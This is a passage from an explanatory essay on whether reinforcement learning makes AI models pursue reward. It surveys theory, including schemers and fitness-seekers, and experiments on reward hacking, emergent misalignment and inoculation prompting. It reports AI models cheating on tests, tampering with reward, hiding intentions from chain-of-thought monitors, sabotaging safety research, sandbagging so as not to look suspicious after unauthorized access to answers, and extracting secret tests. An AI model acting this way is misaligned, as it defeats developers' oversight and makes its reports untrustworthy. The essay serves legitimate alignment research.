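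The second network would pass the test that the boat-racing AI would probably fail, since it follows the points when someone moves them. But it learned to do so because its rewards were visible and their source kept changing, whereas the original trash robot never sees its reward, and the source never moves. The network also never has to choose between reward and a task, because getting the reward is its whole task. So Branwen's example shows that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues reward in a substantial sense, but not that such an agent would tamper with its reward or that most training would produce one.

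Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced inner alignment, suggested a rule that fits both kinds of network. He said people shouldn't generally expect a trained agent to wirehead unless the training environment includes an opportunity to do so.

### What pretraining changes

In 2022, Turner expected an AI to learn about reward too late for reward to become its main concern. To illustrate this argument with the two-weight robot, suppose the robot can't predict its reward early in training. E is then 0, and only *u* rises. By the time *u* reaches 4.6, the robot bins trash 99 per cent of the time, and another reward raises each active weight by only 0.001. If the robot learned to predict reward at that point, *v* would grow very slowly, because the robot's behaviour would have almost no room to improve.

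Turner withdrew this argument in 2025. A pretrained language model can have thoughts about reward from the first episode, and his own account of learning implies that training can strengthen them. In the example, E can be 1 from the start, and *v* may already be above 0. He had noted in the original essay that he hadn't analysed pretraining, and he later explained that he had been picturing a robot and a button.

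He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned a stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may act it out because they see themselves as clever AIs. Developers also seem able to give a language model whatever priorities they choose more easily than he expected, and those could include reward. His other answers to the selection argument don't depend on what the system knows at the start, so the correction doesn't affect them.

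Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He says that to prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that chooses reward without the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, after standard training with no instruction to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving its grader, and not merely find an unintended solution.

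Robot C would pass the 70 per cent mark even though its training never favoured reward over trash. Turner's second, stricter prediction addresses this possibility. To refute it, researchers would also have to show, for example, that the result holds for a model that never read about AI, or that reinforcement learning alone produced the behaviour.

### The behavioral selection model

The selection argument now depends on which motives a system starts with, how much reward each one earns, and what else makes a motive easy to learn. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research combined these factors in their *behavioral selection model*, which Mallen summarizes in Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*.

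The model is a causal graph, with arrows that run from causes to effects. For the trash robot, its main line might be:

action → can in the bin → recorded reward → stronger motive → influence in deployment → long-term results

A motive has influence in deployment if it helps determine what the system does once people are using it. The model is a way to identify which motives lead to actions that preserve or increase that influence. Motives that do this as well as possible are maximally *fit*, and Mallen describes three main families of them.

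*Fitness-seekers* want either influence in deployment or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Whatever they do to get reward in training also strengthens the motive that led them to do it.

*Schemers* want some further outcome, such as paperclips, that they can get only if they have influence. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes a human in this position. Alien scientists train a captive to predict alien text, and operate on his brain whenever he gets a word wrong. If they leave the answers where he can see them, he can copy them to avoid surgery, perhaps with a few deliberate mistakes, without caring about the score for its own sake. A commenter objected that the captive had goals before his training and an AI doesn't. This objection holds for a network with random weights, but less clearly for a pretrained language model.

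The third family consists of mixtures of context-bound motives, which Mallen calls *optimal kludges*. A system might want cans to be in bins when it is in an office, tests to pass when it writes code, and users to be pleased when it chats. None of these motives would get high reward everywhere, but together they could. If the graders make mistakes, the mixture has to include habits that exploit those mistakes, or it will get less reward than a reward-seeker would.

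All three families do about equally well in training, so selection on behaviour can't favour one over the others. The outcome then depends on what Mallen calls *implicit priors*, meaning everything else that makes one motive easier to learn or keep than another. A single aim that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a mixture, because every task can strengthen it. A schemer has such an aim too, but it also needs to reason about when reward no longer serves its plan, so that it can stop seeking reward. If training never uses that reasoning, it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

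Mallen doesn't claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise, or that wanting reward is the most likely form of fitness-seeking. A commenter on his essay also questioned the advantage of a simple goal. The thought "I should do well on evaluations" is a very small part of knowing how to do well on them. A robot that wants reward still has to learn how to find cans, hold them and steer around the furniture. If those skills are nearly all of what the network has to learn, a general desire for reward saves it very little learning.

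### How far a reward-seeker would look ahead

Even if training favours reward-seekers, it may not favour the short-sighted kind. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* (2026), an essay Mallen co-wrote, discusses whether AIs that want reward for its own sake would care only about the current episode or also about rewards to other copies of themselves.

Text about AI usually treats a model as a single character with a name, so a pretrained model may at first count the rewards of all its copies as its own. Training discourages this only if the episodes affect one another. Suppose a model cheats on a task, and in a separate episode a copy of it can earn reward by honestly reporting the cheating. If the copy cares about later episodes, it might hide the cheating so that developers don't block the trick. It then loses the reward for honesty, and training weakens either its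 concern for later episodes or its habit of acting on that concern.

The essay tentatively gives near-future AIs that seek reward as an end a 55 per cent chance of caring only about the current episode, a 25 per cent chance of caring about later episodes and protecting that aim during training, and a 20 per cent chance of caring about later episodes without protecting it. It calls the second and third kinds essentially schemers. The figures are one writer's judgment, and they do not cover how likely training is to produce a reward-seeker in the first place. But they are a reason to doubt that a reward-seeker would automatically have a short horizon and the safety that comes with it.

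### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of the behavioral selection model into equations. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that the model reasons about reward, then

expected reward = q × S + (1 − q) × L

S is the average reward when the model reasons about reward. L, the *local skill*, is the average reward when it relies on habits suited to that task. Training changes all three quantities.

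In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over skills specific to that environment if it earns more from the start and they don't catch up too quickly, or if it starts level with them and improves faster. With many environments, it also matters how much of what is learned in one carries over to the others. If reasoning about reward carries over well and environment-specific skills hardly do, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments this requires, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

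A simplified calculation shows how such a line could arise. Suppose reasoning about reward earns 0.5 more than the local habits for the first 2,000 updates, after which the habits catch up. Suppose also that the step size is 0.1 and that the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully from each environment to the others. Under the plain policy gradient rule, the system rarely strengthens a thought that it rarely has. If it starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of reasoning about reward, it needs about 10 environments to reason this way in half of its attempts before the advantage disappears. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it needs about 100.

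In this simple version, variety favours reward-seeking only because of the assumption that reward-seeking carries over between environments and local habits don't. If local habits also carried over fully, then with 10 environments they might catch up in 200 updates, and the extra environments would give reward-seeking no advantage.

*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble one another, and finds a similar pattern. But the simulations still assume that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. The equations assume that practice at ordinary work doesn't improve reward-seeking, or vice versa, and that a model can reach a perfect score by either route. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and warns against taking the details too seriously.

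Commenters suggested other weaknesses. A skill that carries over between tasks needn't be reward-seeking, since arithmetic carries over too. Reasoning about the grader also takes effort, which the equations leave out. If a system still needs the local skill to do what the grader wants, it might do better to improve that skill and skip that reasoning.

Still, the equations contain measurable quantities, such as how much more reward a model gets when it reasons about its grader and how far that habit spreads to new tasks. According to the essay, measuring these in existing training runs is hopeless because too many things change together. It proposes instead training small language models on tasks where reasoning about the grader helps by a known amount. Researchers could then vary the number of tasks and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting probability, as the equations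 predict.

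## Experiments in which the same reward produces different models

Robots A, B and C are imaginary, and their starting weights guaranteed that they would end up with different motives despite earning identical rewards in training. Experimenters have looked for the same effect in real networks by keeping the training signal fixed and changing something else, such as the instruction given with a task or the starting model.

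The results of these experiments bear on two claims. The first is Turner's claim that reward doesn't determine what a system will want. The second is that errors in the reward do harm, which Yudkowsky's argument depends on and Turner accepts in a modest form. The two claims are compatible, and several of the experiments support both.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end, still jumping over the obstacles. It had learned to run to the right. Højmark and colleagues cite this result as a famous case of a model that does the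 right thing for the wrong reason.

This experiment is a real version of the maze with the red doors. The agent got its reward only by touching the coin, so the reward was correct in every training level. The result is good evidence that a reward doesn't determine an agent's motive, but it isn't evidence that faulty rewards do harm, because this reward wasn't faulty.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The reward function was the same, but an agent that only ran right would now sometimes get no reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this remedy would work on a model that pursues its grader's approval, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants would earn the reward in the new situations too. The CoinRun experiment doesn't provide evidence about such models, because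 its agent has no concept of a grader.

### Cheating with permission

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well through an unintended solution, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model some knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew a model could pass by cheating.

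The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways that the training tasks didn't require. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about deceiving its developers. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

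Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that gave rise to the term, in which a model that had learned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The tests and rewards were the same, and the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the wider misalignment as removed, but Dubiński and colleagues' description of a substantial reduction fits the figures better.

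The policy gradient rule allows the same reward to produce different models. An update has the direction ∇ log π(a | s), where *a* is the answer and *s* is the situation, which for a language model includes the instruction. Equal rewards for the same cheating answer therefore change the weights differently under different instructions. A plausible interpretation is that rewarding a model for cheating without permission makes it more like a character who breaks rules, while rewarding it for cheating with permission makes it more like one who follows instructions.

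The study supports both claims. The same reward produced about the same amount of cheating but very different behaviour elsewhere, so the reward didn't determine what the model became. But the problem started with tests that accepted bad work, and without the extra line, the effects of that error spread far beyond programming.

The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model about cheating beforehand and picked tasks where cheating would work. They were also studying their own company's training methods. They found that further safety training on chats made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

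### Asking for the bad behaviour

The added line is an example of *inoculation prompting*. The developer asks for an unwanted behaviour during training and leaves the request out afterwards, hoping the model will behave that way only when asked. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers and no grader scores the model's own attempts. The mathematics is still close to that of reinforcement learning, because each update is the policy gradient rule with R set to 1 for a given example.

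Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They used the same answers each time but varied the instructions in the training examples. With no special instruction, the model learned to use both Spanish and capitals. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

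Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose a model speaks Spanish 1 per cent of the time by default and 99 per cent when told to, and that one weight controls its general tendency to speak Spanish. With a step size of 0.1, each Spanish example raises that weight by 0.1 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model would have spoken Spanish anyway. The increase is 0.099 without the instruction and 0.001 with it, so the instruction makes the general tendency grow about a hundred times more slowly at first.

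They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three sets of examples: insecure code, reward hacking, and a harmless set in which the model says it has odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model broadly misaligned, and the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the effect each time. The model still kept the narrow habit the examples had taught it. With insecure code, a control instruction that discussed writing code but didn't mention errors gave no protection, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

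Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings, including one closer to the problem of a faulty grader. In that setting, they trained a small model on programming solutions that all passed the visible test without solving the problem. With two of their four inoculating instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They think the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

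The other settings concerned flattery, abusive replies on an internet forum, and restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in each. Instructions that produced more of that behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where this could be measured.

A developer has to know what the bad behaviour is before asking for it, and small changes of wording can matter a lot. Telling a model to *behave* as if the user's solution was correct reduced its later flattery far more than telling it to *respond* that way. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, training with the instruction made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. In preliminary experiments, the instruction's protective effect also seemed to weaken with longer training.

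These studies support both claims for imitation. Bad examples taught bad behaviour, and changing the instruction altered how much of it the model showed later. Neither group tested reinforcement learning, though Tan and colleagues cite other work that did, in which a similar change of instructions reduced specification gaming.

### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether such methods remove misalignment or only hide it. When they changed the test questions to resemble the training material, models that had looked fine in standard tests often misbehaved again. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

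In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. The 90 all used a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time, but when tested with it, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

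Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculating instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only wording very similar to that instruction brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

Other remedies had the same weakness. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, with and without a reminder of their training.

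| Training | Ordinary test | Test with a reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 on the same mixture | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The reminder in the first two rows was only a request to put the answer in a programming format. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect after training on code requested for teaching, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

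All these experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic's model had learned from its own attempts and had reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tried to get closer to those conditions by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, written under an inoculating instruction. When they later repeated the instruction, about 12 per cent of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 22 per cent after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless or opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on their own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment too, but did not eliminate it.

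Two further papers found the same weakness. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts revived more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activity closer to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instruction contained a made-up word that the model had learned to associate with unsafe behaviour. Every later prompt with a cue from training increased misalignment, and a prompt that negated the instruction often did too.

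*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) also cites a result that limits what we can expect from Anthropic's extra line. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, but this didn't prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack. Giving permission in the task's instructions may still work, even though training on such documents doesn't.

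These findings strengthen the case that errors in training do harm, because a remedy can pass the standard tests and still leave some of the damage in place. They also complicate Turner's claim about motives, because a model that is helpful under one prompt and malicious under a slightly different one may not have any single motive for the reward to determine. Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies can be worth using, since they often reduce misbehaviour even when a reminder is present.

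### Honest answers with dishonest reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a perfect grader would prevent cheating. They trained a model only on honest answers, aiming to produce one that cheats, which Turner had suggested might be possible.

They used programming problems that each came with one wrong test, which an honest solution would fail. They first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. They then had it make ten attempts at each problem and threw away every attempt that cheated, which left 146 examples. An AI judge did most of the sorting, but Azarbal read many of the answers and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed.

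Finally, they fine-tuned the same model on the honest answers but left out the instruction to pass the tests at any cost. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before. A model trained on honest answers with the instruction left in cheated less often.

This experiment trained the model to imitate selected answers rather than using reinforcement learning. It works like training with a reward of 1 for every honest answer and 0 for every cheat, except that the instruction is changed between the model's attempt and the update.

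The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In some, it considered a special workaround for the wrong test but then wrote a correct solution. An update applies to the whole response, so it also makes the thoughts before an honest answer more likely, including thoughts about cheating.

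The effect depended on the model. Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on the same examples. GPT-4o then cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a great deal before this training, cheated less. A commenter suggested that those two already thought about cheating, so they had more to learn from the honest answers. Every model still cheated more than it did when the instruction stayed in the training examples.

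Turner counts the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. One commenter replied that since before 2022 researchers had been discussing models that do well in training for the wrong reasons. Another pointed out that the experiment is about written reasoning, whereas Turner's original claim was about the hidden computations that produce it. Training makes the written steps more likely, but it may do so through computations quite different from those that first produced them. A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread on the post objected that removing the cheats makes the training conditions different from the test conditions.

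The experiment supports the claim that correct scores don't determine what a model learns. It doesn't show that incorrect scores are harmless, and the model cheated most when Azarbal and colleagues trained it on cheating answers without the instruction. They think the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, and they tested it only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning was the cause.

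### Random rewards and other model families

A meaningless score can apparently teach a model something useful. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. They measured its improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
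| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29 |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21 |
| Presenting the answer in the right format | 14 |

The gain from random rewards is strange because the plain policy gradient rule predicts no gain. A reward unrelated to the answer produces an average update of zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

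Shao and colleagues attribute this to their algorithm, which stops an update from moving the probability of a choice outside a set range, typically 80 to 120 per cent of its old value. Suppose a model makes some choice 85 per cent of the time. The upper limit would be 102 per cent, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm restricts only decreases, at 68 per cent. Random rewards therefore tend to make common habits more common. Qwen2.5-Math had a useful habit of reasoning by writing out computer code that it never ran, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent.

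The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which didn't have the same useful behavior to strengthen.

Later work cast doubt on the benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed more than half of them word for word. A Llama model completed about 4 per cent. The problems were probably in Qwen's pretraining data, so some of its gains may have come from recalling answers. When Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, accurate rewards improved performance, but random rewards didn't reliably improve it.

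The random-reward results are good evidence that what a model learns in training depends heavily on what the model was like beforehand. They are weaker evidence about motives, since a mathematics score measures skill. They also don't show that errors in reward are harmless, because a developer using a different model, or problems the model hadn't seen before, would have gained little or nothing from the same random reward.

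Model families also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A developer who tested a faulty reward only on Qwen could easily underestimate the harm it would do in other models.

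### The same faulty reward and a better character

In 2026, Khursheed and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to test whether a model with good values would resist a bad reward. They gave some copies *character training*, which taught them a written constitution of five rules, including rules to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then trained both the original model and these copies with rewards for breaking the rules.

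In one experiment, the reward favoured answers to harmful requests that were written as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached only 60 per cent by then, but they had caught up with the original model after 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the rise further, and their rate was 65 per cent after 120 steps. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm was delayed about as long, so that rule doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

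By the end, the models gave harmful answers about equally often, but their reasoning differed. The character-trained models gave 92 per cent of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model argued this way before 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often just treated the request as a mathematics problem.

In the other experiment, the reward came from programming tasks that a model could cheat on. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. But they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike the training tasks. Giving reasons for the rules in the constitution made little difference.

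This strongly supports the claim that errors in reward do harm, because the faulty reward overcame training meant to prevent exactly this behaviour. It supports Turner's claim more weakly, because the reward pushed models with different characters towards similar behaviour on the tasks it covered, as we would expect from the selection argument. The remaining differences were in their reasoning and in their behaviour elsewhere. Khursheed and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the reasoning, and the excuse a model writes may not be what caused its answer. They also studied only one base model, which is small by current standards.

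## Experiments on whether trained models pursue the grader's approval

Khursheed and colleagues trained models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, but the cheating alone doesn't show whether the models wanted anything from their grader. A model might make the same edit to a test out of habit, because it wants the tests to pass, because it wants the grader's approval, or because it is keeping its developers happy until it can pursue some other goal.

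Turner thinks people count such cheating against his 2022 essay because "reward hacking" has two meanings. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the term broadly enough to cover both specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests, and *reward optimization*, such as overwriting a reward function so that it always returns the maximum. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and he says nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. The shared name confused even Turner, who drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed before remembering that he had never made any about specification gaming.

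### What behaviour and written reasoning leave open

Developers can tell a model that cares about their wishes from one that cares about the grader's verdict only where the two differ.

One way to find such cases is to keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them to see whether the model cheats. In his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen points out that catching a model cheating shows that something is wrong but not what the model wants. A schemer would also cheat if honest work scored so badly that training would change the schemer.

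Another option is to read the model's reasoning. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Suppose a coding agent writes that it should make the tests pass to get a higher reward. Turner gives four possible explanations:

- The model uses "reward" loosely, as shorthand for doing well.
- It has read many texts in which AIs reason about reward, and it is continuing the pattern.
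- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It values reward for its own sake.

Only the last of the four is the motive Turner argued against in 2022. The sentence on the screen fits all four, so we can't tell how many models value reward by counting how often they mention it.

Reasoning that doesn't mention the grader is no more conclusive than reasoning that does. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that its final action often doesn't follow clearly from what it did write. Developers could also accidentally make the reasoning less informative. Khursheed and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read the chain of thought was far better at catching cheating in programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained a model to satisfy the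 monitor, it learned to hide its intentions.

Some examples are still hard to explain as loose language. Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number and attached a note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Another model found a hidden grading file that checked for certain text-processing code, then added that code to a program that didn't need it. The researchers chose these transcripts for their clarity, so the examples show that this behavior can happen but not how often it does.

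Models working on long tasks have also shown evidence of interest in graders. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. Højmark and colleagues describe an earlier METR test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests.

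A model that attends closely to its grader may still not aim for the highest possible score. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This suggests a concern with what happened after the grading, or with the opinion of someone other than the automatic grader.

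### An early test of reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested reward tampering directly. According to Turner, the researchers tried to nudge Claude gradually into modifying its own reward function, which was plainly broken. By his count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 1 in 4,000. Even if the count were several times higher, the rate would be far below 1 per cent.

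Turner considers this a successful prediction. A system trying to maximize its reward signal should have used the opportunity much more often, especially after training meant to encourage that. But even a rate of 1 in 4,000 could matter for a model that does millions of tasks.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models pursue reward in general, since a model can act for the sake of reward without tampering with its reward function. Turner acknowledges this, writing that there were no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering and that nobody knew how to test reliably why an AI had acted as it did. A model might also leave its reward function alone because it expects tampering to be caught.

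### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues published a method that tests part of what Turner said nobody could measure. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, a coding agent that pursues a high score will work hard to pass certain tests if it believes they determine its reward, but will put its effort elsewhere once it believes they no longer count.

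The obvious way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers is to state a new preference in the prompt, but capable models may disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that. In another, a model called the stated grader preference a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership. A model may do what people want in order to please a grader, so an honest-looking answer is hard to interpret.

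Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if the grader had the preference in question. Each set contained about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The documents described what the grader rewarded but didn't show any AI complying with it, because a model trained on such examples could copy the behaviour without caring about the grader.

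The preferences concerned three harmless points of style in the Python programming language: whether to build a list with a *comprehension* (a compact one-line expression) or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors and carry on or stop at once. The code works either way, so a model has no practical reason to favour either style.

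The researchers first tried giving each model documents about only one authority, but this failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its users might copy the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too.

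The solution was to set two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measurement is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

If one copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. The gap is zero both for a model that ignores the grader and users and for one that gives them equal weight.

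Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate near 100 per cent can't rise much further and one near 0 can't fall much further. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent is a change of 0.4 in log-odds, while one from 89 to 99 per cent is a change of 2.5.

### Models with known loyalties

To check the method on models whose aims they already knew, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

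For each of these, they told the original model to serve the chosen authority in a workspace full of conflicting instructions. They kept only the attempts in which it did so, and had it rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that authority were its own aim. They then trained a copy of the model on these rewritten attempts.

On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents put the grader in conflict with users. The method also worked on three harder sets of tasks, except with the model trained to please users, whose average gap across those sets slightly favoured the grader.

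Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and OpenAI models tend to put company policy above users' requests. The trained model had also learned its loyalty less thoroughly than the other two, according to separate checks. Its gap had still shifted towards users after training.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the result. If the method can produce a gap in the grader's favour even for a model trained to serve users, then such a gap isn't enough to show that a model mainly pursues the grader's approval. Changes in the gap during training are better evidence than its size at any one time. Differences in how convincing the documents are could inflate every gap, but the documents are the same each time, so these differences can't easily explain why the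 gap grows.

The three models may also be poor stand-ins for a model trained at length with reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues trained them on relatively few examples and think the models may have learned surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

### Four points in one training run

The researchers then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of o3, copies of the model that OpenAI saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so these checkpoints weren't the o3 that OpenAI released.

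They tested three points of style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. For this they trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all, and evaluated them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little.

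This comparison makes some alternative explanations less likely. For example, if the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, the gaps between users and leadership should also have grown. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether longer reasoning gave the later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents. They concluded that neither this nor the other alternatives they examined could explain the rise.

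The gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks and on a set where the model could break a promise. On two other sets, one of ethical dilemmas and one drawn from practical programming exercises, the gap grew for some pairs of authorities and was uncertain or slightly negative for others. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or they may recall the documents less often.

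### Honesty that depends on the grader

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead of punctuation. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

They then gave the model a programming task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

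| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. In log-odds, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2.

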